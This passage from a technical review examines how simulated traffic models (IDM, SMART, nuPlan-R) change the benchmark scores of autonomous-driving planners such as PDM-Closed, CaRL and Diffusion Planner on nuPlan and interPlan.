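In the merge, if B's strip is 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane, the ego vehicle could cross the lane marking by 0.8 metres before B began to brake. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe a way to make B respond sooner: the simulator lengthens the outlines of all other objects in proportion to their speed. A merging car's outline can then reach B's strip before the car does. However, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues report in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) that IDM traffic ignored vehicles in the neighbouring lane even when the two lanes were about to merge. The lengthened outline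 probably extends straight ahead, so it would miss B's strip while the two cars drive side by side.

IDM traffic never leaves the centreline, so a simulated vehicle cannot repeat a lane change that the real driver made. Karnchanachari and colleagues considered the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists too uncooperative to model easily, so both follow their recorded movements even in the reactive mode.

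They had also tried motion-forecasting models, which learn from recordings to predict where road users will go. One of these, LaneGCN, predicted each vehicle separately, so the predicted paths could collide. Such models also tend to become unrealistic when a simulation departs from their training data, and they ran so slowly that the number of simulated vehicles had to be limited. The IDM needs no training and little computation, and each vehicle responds to the one ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that it produces fewer false collisions than replay and lets scenes run longer.

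IDM traffic can differ considerably from the recorded traffic within 15 seconds. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues moved the ego vehicle along the path that the human driver had taken. It scored 94 in replayed traffic and 80 in IDM traffic. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues repeated the test in *CaRL* (2025), and the average collision score fell from 98.8 in replayed traffic to 85.6 in IDM traffic. So in at least one run in eight, the human's path was safe in the recorded traffic but led to a collision in the IDM traffic. The ego vehicle was following a fixed path and could not react, so these collisions do not show that people drive badly.

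Dauner and colleagues saw faults in both modes. They called replayed vehicles excessively aggressive and IDM traffic unrealistically passive.

### The IDM as a planner

An IDM planner works much like a vehicle in the IDM traffic, except that it follows the route to the ego vehicle's destination. Dauner and colleagues gave theirs a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and the speed limit as its desired speed.

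In tests by Karnchanachari and colleagues, an IDM planner scored 76 in IDM traffic and 73 under replay. UrbanDriver, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, scored 67 and 68. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that the IDM planner might have an unfair advantage in IDM traffic, because the planner and the traffic are based on similar assumptions. That can explain only part of its lead, which was 9 points in IDM traffic and 5 under replay. In scenes where the human driver had started a lane change, UrbanDriver did better in both modes, scoring 81 under replay to the IDM planner's 61.

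While tuning their IDM planner, Dauner and colleagues noticed that no single desired speed suited every scene. A high value made the car aggressive, and a low one made it too slow. They therefore built PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model), a planner that tries several speeds and chooses among them.

PDM-Closed finds the centreline of its route and predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction. It then generates 15 proposals by combining five desired speeds, from 20 to 100% of the speed limit, with three paths, one along the centreline and the others a metre to its left and right. The IDM controls the speed in each proposal. PDM-Closed simulates all 15 for four seconds, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. If that proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, PDM-Closed makes an emergency stop instead.

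Dauner and colleagues also raised the maximum acceleration to 1.5 m/s² and the exponent δ from 4 to 10 to help the car make progress. At 80% of its desired speed on an empty road, a car with δ = 10 accelerates at 89% of its maximum, compared with 59% for δ = 4.

They tested the planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes that became a common standard:

| Control of the ego vehicle | IDM traffic | Replayed traffic |
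|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 |
| IDM planner | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN, the best learned planner in the test | 72 | 73 |
| Path of the human driver | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Closed's improvement over the IDM planner did not depend on any one component. Its score in IDM traffic fell to 86 without the predictions, 88 without the choice of speeds and 89 without the sideways offsets.

The planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which had 25 teams, was also built on PDM-Closed. It added a neural network that corrected only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller ignores that part, so the network did not affect how the car drove. The team added the network for the open-loop part of the challenge, and on Val14 it raised PDM-Closed's open-loop score from 42 to 84.

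Some of PDM-Closed's success probably comes from how closely it matches nuPlan's test. It simulates its proposals with the same controller as nuPlan and scores them with the same weights and nearly the same formula, whereas a planner on a real road has no such formula to optimise.

### Strong rules or an easy test

Dauner and colleagues took the results as evidence that simple driving rules work well. The IDM, published in 2000, beat every learned planner in their closed-loop comparison, even though researchers had often justified learned planners by saying that rules generalise poorly. A year later, Hallgarten, who had helped develop PDM-Closed, and other colleagues were more sceptical. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its nearly perfect score suggested to them that nuPlan mostly tests basic driving.

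To find out whether nuPlan contained harder situations, Hallgarten and colleagues looked at the scenes labelled as lane changes in which PDM-Closed had scored below 90. The human driver had changed lanes in these scenes, but the route never required it. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, gave PDM-Closed a stricter collision check and measured its score for each scene type in IDM traffic. By staying in its lane, PDM-Closed scored 94.3 in the lane-change scenes, above its overall average of 92.4.

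Hallgarten and colleagues also examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed had scored below 60:

| Cause of the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle started in an unsafe position | 13 |
| Object appeared suddenly | 7 |
| IDM traffic behaved dangerously, for example by running a red light | 8 |
| Basic planner error, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a replayed pedestrian | 6 |
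| Collision with IDM traffic in a merge | 4 |

The first three causes are faults in the simulation, and they account for 28 of the 51 scenes. PDM-Closed lost between 40 and 100 points in each of these 28 scenes, and together these losses lowered its average over all 1,118 scenes by between 1 and 2.5 points. A difference of a point or two between leading planners may therefore have little to do with how well they drive.

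Both readings are partly right. Following a lane without hitting anything is a large part of ordinary driving, and the learned planners of 2023 were worse at it than PDM-Closed. But PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so it could not have scored 92 if the test had often required lane changes. Distelzweig and colleagues later used harder scenes to test the claim that nuPlan is too easy.

More recent evidence suggests that PDM-Closed's caution generalises better than its ability to make progress. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran it in nuPlan's simulator on 1,182 scenes from San Francisco and four German cities, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than the original scenes. Its score fell significantly, mainly because it made too little progress, but it had the fewest collisions of the planners they tested. Planners trained to imitate human drivers lost up to 76% of their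 scores.

### interPlan: obstacles, jaywalkers and required lane changes

Hallgarten and colleagues built a harder benchmark, interPlan, by altering 80 nuPlan scenes. They added construction zones, crashed cars, parked vehicles and pedestrians who step into the road as the ego vehicle approaches. In 30 scenes, they moved the destination so that the ego vehicle had to change lanes in low-, medium- or high-density traffic. They also adjusted the score to include the share of required lane changes that the planner completed, and they gave a zero to any planner that got stuck behind an obstacle.

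They tested an IDM planner, the same planner with MOBIL choosing its lane, and PDM-Closed. Each category contains ten scenes:

| Scenes | IDM planner | IDM planner with MOBIL | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 0 | 21 | 18 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaywalkers | 66 | 66 | 48 |
| Moving around a parked vehicle | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Lane change, low density | 61 | 71 | 62 |
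| Lane change, medium density | 61 | 21 | 62 |
| Lane change, high density | 61 | 70 | 62 |
| **interPlan overall** | **31** | **31** | **42** |
| Val14, for comparison | 77 | 75 | 92 |

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42, and the IDM planner's from 77 to 31. PDM-Closed could often get past a parked vehicle by driving a metre to one side, but with jaywalkers it did worse than the simpler IDM planner. Hallgarten and colleagues explain that it looks only two seconds ahead when it compares speeds, which in two scenes left it too little time to avoid the pedestrian. In another, it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

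Adding MOBIL left the IDM planner's total at 31. Scores rose by a combined 40 points for construction zones and for lane changes in low and high density, but fell by 40 points for lane changes in medium density. MOBIL did not help at accident sites or in overtaking, probably because passing the obstacle requires using the oncoming lane, which MOBIL does not consider.

The total score was the same with and without MOBIL, but the car drove very differently. In the lane-change scenes, the IDM planner without MOBIL never reached the required lane and never caused a collision. With MOBIL, it reached the lane 52% of the time but avoided collisions in only 80% of the scenes. The planner without MOBIL still scored 61 in these scenes, so interPlan, like nuPlan, gives a lot of credit for safe driving that does not reach the goal.

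Some of the collisions happened because the ego vehicle swayed from side to side as it changed lanes, a fault of the controller, not of MOBIL. Others happened because MOBIL wrongly predicted that a vehicle approaching from behind would brake. Hallgarten and colleagues added an assertive version of the IDM traffic, which does not react to the ego vehicle until the ego vehicle is completely in the lane. The lane-change scenes contain standard drivers, assertive drivers or both.

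The low score in medium density may be a peculiarity of those ten scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues also tested planners in which a language model chose a manoeuvre, such as merging left, and PDM-Closed carried it out. With three different language models, these planners also did worst in medium density. The best of them scored 53 overall, 11 points more than PDM-Closed alone. Much of PDM-Closed's weakness in interPlan therefore seems to be in deciding where to go rather than controlling the car.

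interPlan made the ego vehicle's task harder, but the surrounding traffic was still IDM. Neither the standard nor the assertive drivers slow down beforehand to let the ego vehicle in or speed up to keep it out. Hallgarten and colleagues mention edging into the lane and waiting for the other vehicle to brake as one strategy that can succeed. They say that realistic traffic was not their main aim, and they suggest that traffic learned from data could make the benchmark more varied and challenging.

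### CaRL and later results

PDM-Closed lost its lead over learned planners in 2025, when Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL, a small neural network, by reinforcement learning. The first version was rewarded mainly for how much of the route it completed, with deductions for offences such as speeding, and a collision ended the run. It scored 90.6 on Val14 in IDM traffic and 91.3 under replay. A second version, trained for twice as long with a reward that used the same weights as nuPlan's score, scored 93.1 and 93.9, making it the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both modes. The longer training may also have helped, so the roughly 2.5-point improvement is an upper estimate of the gain from matching nuPlan's weights.

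Half of CaRL's training runs used IDM traffic, the same kind of traffic as in the test. Planners that learn by imitating recorded drivers do not train in IDM traffic, and many score lower in the reactive mode than under replay. Diffusion Planner, for instance, scored 89.6 under replay and 82.7 in IDM traffic. Training with IDM drivers is not essential, however, since GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 in nuPlan's IDM traffic after learning in simulations where it controlled every vehicle.

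By April 2026, Le Large and colleagues had scored 94.2 in IDM traffic and 95.6 under replay by combining PDM-Closed with a learned planner and choosing the better proposal at each step. Under nuPlan's rules, the combined planner still caused 16 collisions in IDM traffic. They judged that no planner could have avoided ten of these and that two more were not the ego vehicle's fault. Planners therefore have little room left to improve on Val14.

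The same combination scored 54.1 on interPlan, which leaves much more room for improvement. But scores from different papers may not be comparable, since *G2DP* (2026) describes interPlan as having 335 scenes instead of 80.

Researchers still use both of nuPlan's modes, and which planner scores higher can depend on the mode. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) lists published results for Test14-hard, a selection of difficult nuPlan scenes. Diffusion Planner scored 76.0 under replay and PDM-Closed 65.1, but in IDM traffic PDM-Closed scored 75.2 and Diffusion Planner 69.2. This fits the warning by Karnchanachari and colleagues that IDM traffic may favour planners based on the IDM. However, PDM-Closed may also have lost points under replay because the other vehicles could not react to it.

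## 2025: replacing IDM traffic with learned traffic in the same benchmark

In October 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues kept nuPlan's scenes, planners and score but replaced the IDM with a learned model, SMART, to drive the surrounding vehicles. Nearly all the planners scored lower, and the study concluded that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are. A month later, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, also replaced the IDM with a learned model. In their traffic, most of the planners that imitate human drivers scored higher, as if IDM traffic had made them look worse than they are. The two studies share seven planners and one set of scenes, so it is possible to look for the cause of the disagreement.

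### How SMART drives the surrounding vehicles

SMART chooses from a fixed list of 1,024 movements, each lasting half a second. To train it, Hagedorn and colleagues cut the recorded driving from 150,000 nuPlan scenes into half-second pieces and matched each piece to a similar movement on the list. The network receives the road layout and the last second of the vehicles' movement, and learns to give a high probability to the movement the real vehicle made next.

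Perfect recordings contain no examples of vehicles that are slightly out of place, so a network trained only on them tends to make small errors that grow during a simulation. Hagedorn and colleagues therefore added errors to the training data by replacing the best-matching movement with a random choice from the six closest and continuing from the resulting position, so the network also had to learn how to recover.

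During a test, the simulator repeats these steps every half second:

1. It gives SMART the current scene, including the ego vehicle.
2. SMART calculates how probable each movement on the list is for each vehicle.
3. The simulator picks the most probable movement, which makes the test repeatable.
4. It converts the movement into positions a tenth of a second apart and moves the vehicle through them.

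*SMART* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports an average computation time of under 10 milliseconds per step, so running thousands of tests is practical.

### Nearly every score fell

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners on Val14 and the harder Test14-hard, and also ran the tests with the ego vehicle following the human driver's recorded path. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) created Test14-hard in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type in which it scored lowest.

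| Control of the ego vehicle | Type | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's path | – | 94 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
| IDM planner | rules | 76 | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | mixed | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| GameFormer | mixed | 81 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| DTPP | mixed | 64 | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
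| PLUTO | mixed | 93 | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| UrbanDriver | imitation | 53 | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 59 | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 73 | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 50 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL | reinforcement | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

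When SMART replaced the IDM on Val14, the imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average and the two rule-based planners lost 2.0. On Test14-hard, the average losses were 2.8 points for the imitation planners and 4.5 for the rule-based ones. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation planners deteriorate in easy scenes and rule-based planners in hard ones. The conclusion about rule-based planners depends on the IDM planner alone, which lost 7 points on Test14-hard. PDM-Closed, the other rule-based planner, lost less there than on Val14.

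CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation, ranked first on both sets when SMART simulated the traffic. On Test14-hard, it scored 8 points higher than PDM-Closed.

According to the study, IDM traffic also distorts planner rankings, but these scores show little sign of that. On Val14, the only clear change is that PDM-Open overtakes GC-PGP. On Test14-hard, PlanTF overtakes the IDM planner, and Diffusion Planner moves a point ahead of GameFormer. A developer who used IDM traffic only to decide which of two planners was better would usually have got the same answer with learned traffic.

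The human driver's path lost 4 points on Val14 and 5 on Test14-hard, while the planners lost an average of 3.9 and 3.7. Because the path is fixed, its loss comes entirely from the traffic. Much of the planners' loss may therefore also come from traffic that gets in the way of any car more often, rather than from weaknesses that did not show up in IDM traffic.

### Better in lane changes, worse in queues

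The change in score varies widely between types of scene, which the averages do not show. The table gives the change from IDM to SMART traffic on Val14, averaged over the 13 planners and calculated from the values that Hagedorn and colleagues report.

| Type of scene | Average change |
|---|---|
| Starting a right turn | +1.6 |
| Lane change | +1.5 |
| Passing a pick-up and drop-off area | +0.8 |
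| Starting a left turn | −1.3 |
| Stopping behind another vehicle | −10.2 |
| Following another vehicle | −11.3 |
| Standing in traffic | −11.5 |
| Behind a long vehicle | −13.8 |

Ten of the 13 planners scored higher in the lane-change scenes with SMART traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that SMART accounts for all nearby traffic, so its vehicles can respond to those in other lanes. IDM traffic is at its worst with an IDM planner, because neither considers the next lane and vehicles seem to appear suddenly when they change lanes. The IDM planner gained 9 points in lane changes and 12 in pick-up and drop-off areas when SMART replaced the IDM traffic. Low scores in such scenes can therefore result from the simulated traffic.

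The largest losses are more surprising, because they occur where the ego vehicle only has to follow or wait behind another vehicle. The IDM's inventors designed it for this task, which requires hardly any negotiation. Harder negotiation with more lifelike drivers therefore probably doesn't explain most of the fall on Val14.

### Lane changes in dense traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues also used interPlan's 30 lane-change scenes. The table gives the scores of eight of the planners, first in IDM traffic and then in SMART traffic.

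| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PLUTO | 67 → 66 | 42 → 43 | 48 → 37 |
| PlanCNN | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

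The ranking of the 13 planners changes in dense traffic. PlanTF and DTPP were the best when IDM controlled the traffic, but the simple IDM planner came first when SMART controlled it.

According to Hagedorn and colleagues, learned planners degrade abruptly at their limits, while rule-based planners maintain reasonable basic behaviour. PlanCNN fits this description, as its score in SMART traffic drops from 56 to 12 and then to 0 as density rises. GC-PGP and PDM-Open also end at 0, which means that all three planners failed in all ten scenes at the highest density. But CaRL declines steeply but steadily, losing 20 points at each step, and Diffusion Planner and PlanTF both score higher in dense traffic than in light traffic. With only ten scenes per density, one failed run can change an average by up to 10 points.

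The rule-based planners' scores decline gradually because PDM-Closed and the IDM planner stay in their lane, which avoids the manoeuvre in which the learned planners fail and still earns about 60 points in interPlan. Staying in lane is sensible when the gap is too small, but it does not show that these planners can merge well.

In one dense scene, CaRL changed lanes suddenly inside a junction and collided with a SMART vehicle. CaRL had done half of its training in IDM traffic, and Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that learned planners need more varied traffic during training too.

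*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that the choice of traffic can reverse a result. It compared two ways of choosing among possible paths for the ego vehicle. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes, assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed and direction. BIBeR predicts the other vehicles with a neural network and then estimates how they and the ego vehicle would adapt to each other. On the same 30 scenes, SPDM outscored BIBeR 84 to 81 in IDM traffic, but BIBeR outscored SPDM 70 to 63 in SMART traffic. In SMART traffic, SPDM came too close to a collision in ten scenes and BIBeR in four. A planner has little to gain from anticipating other vehicles' responses in IDM traffic, because IDM vehicles do not respond across lanes.

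### nuPlan-R: diffusion traffic around the ego vehicle

Peng and colleagues based their traffic on Nexus, a model from *Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation* (2025). Nexus is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise in place of the vehicles' future positions and removes it in steps until plausible paths remain. It uses a separate noise level for each vehicle at each moment, with little noise on the past and the vehicle's goal and a lot on the future, so the future it generates fits that past and goal. When the ego vehicle moves, the simulator inserts its new position, and the model adjusts the other vehicles' paths.

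This traffic controls only the vehicles that matter most to the ego vehicle. Peng and colleagues give each surrounding vehicle an interaction score:

score = w_d · exp(−d/d₀) + w_v · |Δv| / |Δv|_max + w_h · (1 − |cos Δθ|)

Here d is the distance to the ego vehicle, Δv is the relative speed, and Δθ is the difference in heading. d₀ is a distance threshold, and the three w terms are weights. The k vehicles with the highest scores become reactive, and the others follow their recorded trajectories. The paper gives no value for k.

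In the merge from the slip road, B and the ego vehicle travel in almost the same direction at almost the same speed, so the second and third terms are close to zero and B's score depends almost entirely on distance. An oncoming car has a high relative speed, so it may well score higher. If B is not among the top k, it follows its recording whatever the ego vehicle does.

Peng and colleagues first measured the traffic itself, running each kind of traffic for eight seconds on Test14-hard with Diffusion Planner driving the ego vehicle. "Variety" is an entropy that rises as the vehicles' paths differ more in end point, length and curvature.

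| Traffic | Variety | Off the road | Collisions among other vehicles | Collisions with the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0.988 | 4.36% | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 0.841 | 0% | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| Nexus | 0.975 | 5.53% | 0.42% | 1.75% |
| nuPlan-R | 0.987 | 4.79% | 0.44% | 1.45% |

The IDM's off-road rate is zero because its vehicles follow lane centrelines. The recorded vehicles left the mapped road area in 4.36% of cases, probably because of driveways, parking areas and labelling errors, so the IDM's rate of zero is safe but unrealistic.

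IDM vehicles collided with the ego vehicle more often than recorded vehicles did, even though recorded vehicles cannot react. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the IDM's late response to anything except the vehicle ahead. At one junction, an IDM vehicle followed its centreline into the ego vehicle's path, while a nuPlan-R vehicle adjusted its turn. IDM braking had sharply reduced collisions in Li and colleagues' simulations, where vehicles kept to their recorded paths. The braking may therefore be less of a problem than nuPlan's centrelines and desired speeds, which take vehicles to places where the real ones never were.

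The good values for nuPlan-R are weaker evidence than they look, because the measurements may include the replayed vehicles. If so, the values would be close to the recording whatever the reactive vehicles do. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) tested Nexus without replayed vehicles by having it generate whole scenes, and only 32% of the scenes on one dataset and 62% on another were free of collisions, off-road driving and impossible movements.

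Peng and colleagues then tested eight planners on Test14-hard and on Test14-random, which contains randomly chosen scenes of the same types. These are the results for Test14-random:

| Control of the ego vehicle | IDM traffic | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver's path | 75.9 | 94.3 |
| IDM planner | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| GC-PGP | 56.5 | 59.8 |
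| UrbanDriver | 60.9 | 66.2 |
| RasterModel | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the IDM's simple behaviour and that learned planners are better in realistic traffic. Four of the five learned planners improved, but RasterModel, an early neural network, got worse on both sets. PDM-Closed still had the highest score of any planner on Test14-random.

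On Test14-hard, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF overtook PDM-Closed in the ranking. Peng and colleagues also counted the runs in which safety, comfort, progress and the other main components all scored above one half. PlanTF met this threshold in 67% of the hard scenes and PDM-Closed in 47%, although both scored above zero in about 80%.

### The same scenes in four kinds of traffic

The next table compares the seven shared planners on Test14-hard. The replay scores come from Cheng and colleagues, except Diffusion Planner's, which comes from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025). The IDM scores come from Peng and colleagues. Hagedorn and colleagues measured nearly the same values, except for UrbanDriver, which scored 41 in their tests.

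| Control of the ego vehicle | SMART | IDM | nuPlan-R | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's path | 64 | 69 | 86 | 86 |
| IDM planner | 55 | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| PDM-Closed | 74 | 75 | 67 | 65 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 72 | 76 | 67 | 66 |
| UrbanDriver | 38 | 49 | 56 | 52 |
| GC-PGP | 41 | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| PlanTF | 58 | 60 | 73 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 63 | 69 | 76 | 76 |

In both studies, the three planners that use rules lose points when learned traffic replaces the IDM. The four imitation planners lose points in SMART traffic but gain them in nuPlan-R.

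The seven planners' nuPlan-R scores differ by an average of 1.9 points from their replay scores and 7.3 points from their IDM scores. For every planner, switching from the IDM to nuPlan-R changed the score in the same direction as switching to replay. Peng and colleagues' planner results therefore seem to reflect mostly the difference between the IDM and the recording, with a small contribution from the reactive vehicles. The imitation planners' gains are consistent with Jaeger and colleagues' earlier observation that such planners have difficulty adapting from recorded traffic to the IDM.

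The reactive vehicles may be reacting to the ego vehicle even though planners score close to their replay scores. Good simulated drivers would behave much like the recorded ones as long as the ego vehicle drives much like the recorded human. Six of the seven planners also score slightly higher in nuPlan-R than under replay, as expected if some vehicles now avoid the ego vehicle. But Nexus also steers vehicles towards goals, and Peng and colleagues do not say where the goals come from. If the goals are the vehicles' recorded destinations, Nexus steers even the reactive vehicles back towards the recording. The study does not include planner scores with every vehicle reactive, which would help to settle the question.

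The choice of scenes also contributes to PDM-Closed's poor result. Its IDM score is about 10 points above its replay score on Test14-hard, but less than 2 points above it on Test14-random. The large gap on the hard scenes suggests that Cheng and colleagues used replay to pick out PDM-Closed's worst runs. If so, PDM-Closed will repeat many of those failures in traffic that resembles replay, and avoid some of them by chance in different traffic. Its 8-point loss in nuPlan-R on Test14-hard, compared with 1 point on Test14-random, is therefore weak evidence that rule-based planners cannot cope with realistic drivers.

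### Is SMART traffic harder or just different?

If nuPlan-R is close to replay, the more important question is why planners do worse in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. The human driver's path is a useful check because its outcome in the real traffic was recorded. Yet on Val14, this path scored even lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic.

SMART may be realistic despite this result, since real drivers could have behaved differently on another day and a fixed path cannot adapt to them. But the result is hard to reconcile with the accuracy that Hagedorn and colleagues report. Over eight seconds, SMART vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM vehicles. Vehicles that close to their recorded positions should rarely get in the way of the recorded human path. The errors may grow in the remaining seven seconds of a run, or the accuracy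 test may have been easier than the planner test.

One possible cause is that the simulator always picks SMART's most probable movement. Suppose SMART gives a stationary car a 60% chance of staying put for the next half second and a 40% chance of setting off. If the simulator drew movements at random with these probabilities, the car would still be waiting after five seconds only 0.6% of the time, but because it always picks the most probable movement, the car stays there until something else in the scene changes. This would explain why the scores fell so much in queues and behind other vehicles. Cars can't be getting stuck this way everywhere, since Hagedorn and colleagues observed SMART vehicles in turning lanes entering junctions much sooner than IDM vehicles.

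The rule also removes less common behavior, so a planner is tested only against the most common response in each situation. If 40% of drivers in B's position would let the ego vehicle in and 60% would not, B never lets it in. The software that Hagedorn and colleagues released can also choose movements at random, which they name as a next step.

Distelzweig and colleagues found that SPDM's total score on Test14-hard dropped from 80.8 to 75.0 when SMART replaced the IDM. Its scores for comfort and time to collision stayed the same, and its collision score improved slightly, but it got stuck more often. The share of runs in which it covered at least a fifth of the human's distance, and so avoided a score of zero, fell from 94.9% to 88.2%. A run just above that limit with everything else right scores 75, so the additional zeros account for about 5 of the 5.8 points lost.

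The learned models may also differ from each other. *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) tested an IDM planner in several kinds of traffic, including IDM vehicles and vehicles controlled by two learned models, Trajeglish and CtRL-Sim. Trajeglish, like SMART, predicts one short movement after another. The planner collided more often with IDM and Trajeglish vehicles than with CtRL-Sim vehicles, so replacing the IDM with a learned model does not by itself produce drivers that coordinate well with the ego vehicle.

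### Does the score reward closeness to the recording?

A third group, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, proposed in July 2026 that part of the change in scores comes from the scoring rules. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, they tested their own planner on 150 scenes and scored it with 25 rules. Two of the rules measure how far the car is from the human driver's recorded position, so the human's path always gets 100% on them, however badly the human drove.

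Their planner scored 10.1 percentage points below the human on the two rules, but only 0.04 points below on 16 safety and traffic rules. It did worse than the human in 44 scenes when scored on all 25 rules, and in 30 when scored on only the 16. Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that reactive traffic makes the recorded path harder to follow, so a score that includes such rules will fall even if the driving is just as good. They suggest that this explains part of the changes that the two nuPlan studies found.

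The argument as they present it does not fit those studies. They state in their own review of benchmarks that nuPlan's closed-loop score contains no rule of this kind. They also ran their experiments in a different simulator, with only IDM traffic, so they did not observe what happens to a score when the traffic changes.

But they treat nuPlan's progress measure as independent of the recording, which seems to be an oversight. By their definition, a measure depends on the recording if the same drive would get a different result with a different recording. In nuPlan, a car that covers 100 metres gets the full progress score if the human in the recording covered 100 metres, and half that score if the human covered 200.

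Suppose the human driver followed a leader for 160 metres in the recording, but in the simulation a SMART vehicle stops in the lane. An ego vehicle that waits behind it after 30 metres has covered 19% of the human's distance and scores zero, although it has broken no traffic rule. In nuPlan-R, most vehicles follow their recordings, so the human's distance usually remains achievable. The argument therefore does apply to nuPlan, in a narrower form. It fits SPDM's losses well but cannot explain why the human driver's path lost points, because that path always covers the full distance.

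Whether the zero score is fair depends on why the SMART vehicle stopped. Hagedorn and colleagues describe one scene in which a SMART vehicle turned right and stopped at the side of the road, and CaRL steered around it. A planner that waits behind such a vehicle should lose points. But if the vehicle stopped only because standing still was slightly more likely at every step, the zero results from a flaw in the simulation.

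### Planners that predict human drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues offer a different reason why IDM traffic may hold learned planners back. A network trained to predict human drivers cannot reliably predict IDM vehicles, which do not drive like humans. In their tests of predictions a tenth of a second ahead, assuming that each vehicle would keep its speed was more accurate than their neural network in both IDM and SMART traffic, but the gap was smaller with SMART.

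Unfamiliar driving probably explains some of the gap between replay and IDM scores, and BIBeR's success in SMART lane changes supports this. But all six imitation planners did worse when SMART replaced the IDM, except PDM-Open on Test14-hard, and they should have improved if unfamiliar driving were their main problem. Either SMART vehicles are also unfamiliar in some way, or they leave less room and the resulting losses outweigh the benefit of more human-like driving.

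The evidence for the IDM's faults is therefore strongest where the ego vehicle has to interact with traffic in another lane. In those scenarios, many planners scored higher with SMART traffic, and dense SMART traffic revealed weaknesses in planners that had passed with IDM traffic. The general fall in scores of about 4 points is harder to interpret until someone repeats the test with randomly chosen movements.

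Researchers have continued to use the IDM. *DriveAnchor* (June 2026) runs nuPlan's reactive mode with the official IDM settings. In October, *ExecDiffuser* reported its largest gains over Diffusion Planner in the reactive mode, 4.7 points on Val14 and 5.4 on Test14-hard, and called them particularly relevant because that mode captures how the ego vehicle affects later interactions. For a planner that imitates human drivers, such a gain may equally mean that it copes better with the IDM.

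## 2025 to 2026: measuring realism and testing planners against several kinds of traffic

The two nuPlan studies judged simulated traffic mainly by how planners scored in it. Researchers can also compare simulated vehicles with recorded ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), by Montali, Lambert and colleagues, describes a public competition whose measure for this is widely used. They wanted traffic between replayed vehicles, which they found too aggressive, and IDM vehicles, which they called "overly accommodating and reactive".

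### How the Waymo measure scores realism

The simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, then simulates up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians for the next eight seconds. It does this 32 times because real drivers in the same situation do not all act the same way. The measurements of each road user's motion are speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate. The measurements of interaction are the distance to the nearest object, the time to collision and whether a collision occurs. The measurements of map-keeping are the distance to the road edge and whether the road user leaves the road.

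For each measurement, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into a histogram and looks up how common the recorded values are in it. If p(xₜ) is the share of simulated speeds in the same band as the recorded speed at time step t, the speed score over T time steps is

m = exp[(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ)]

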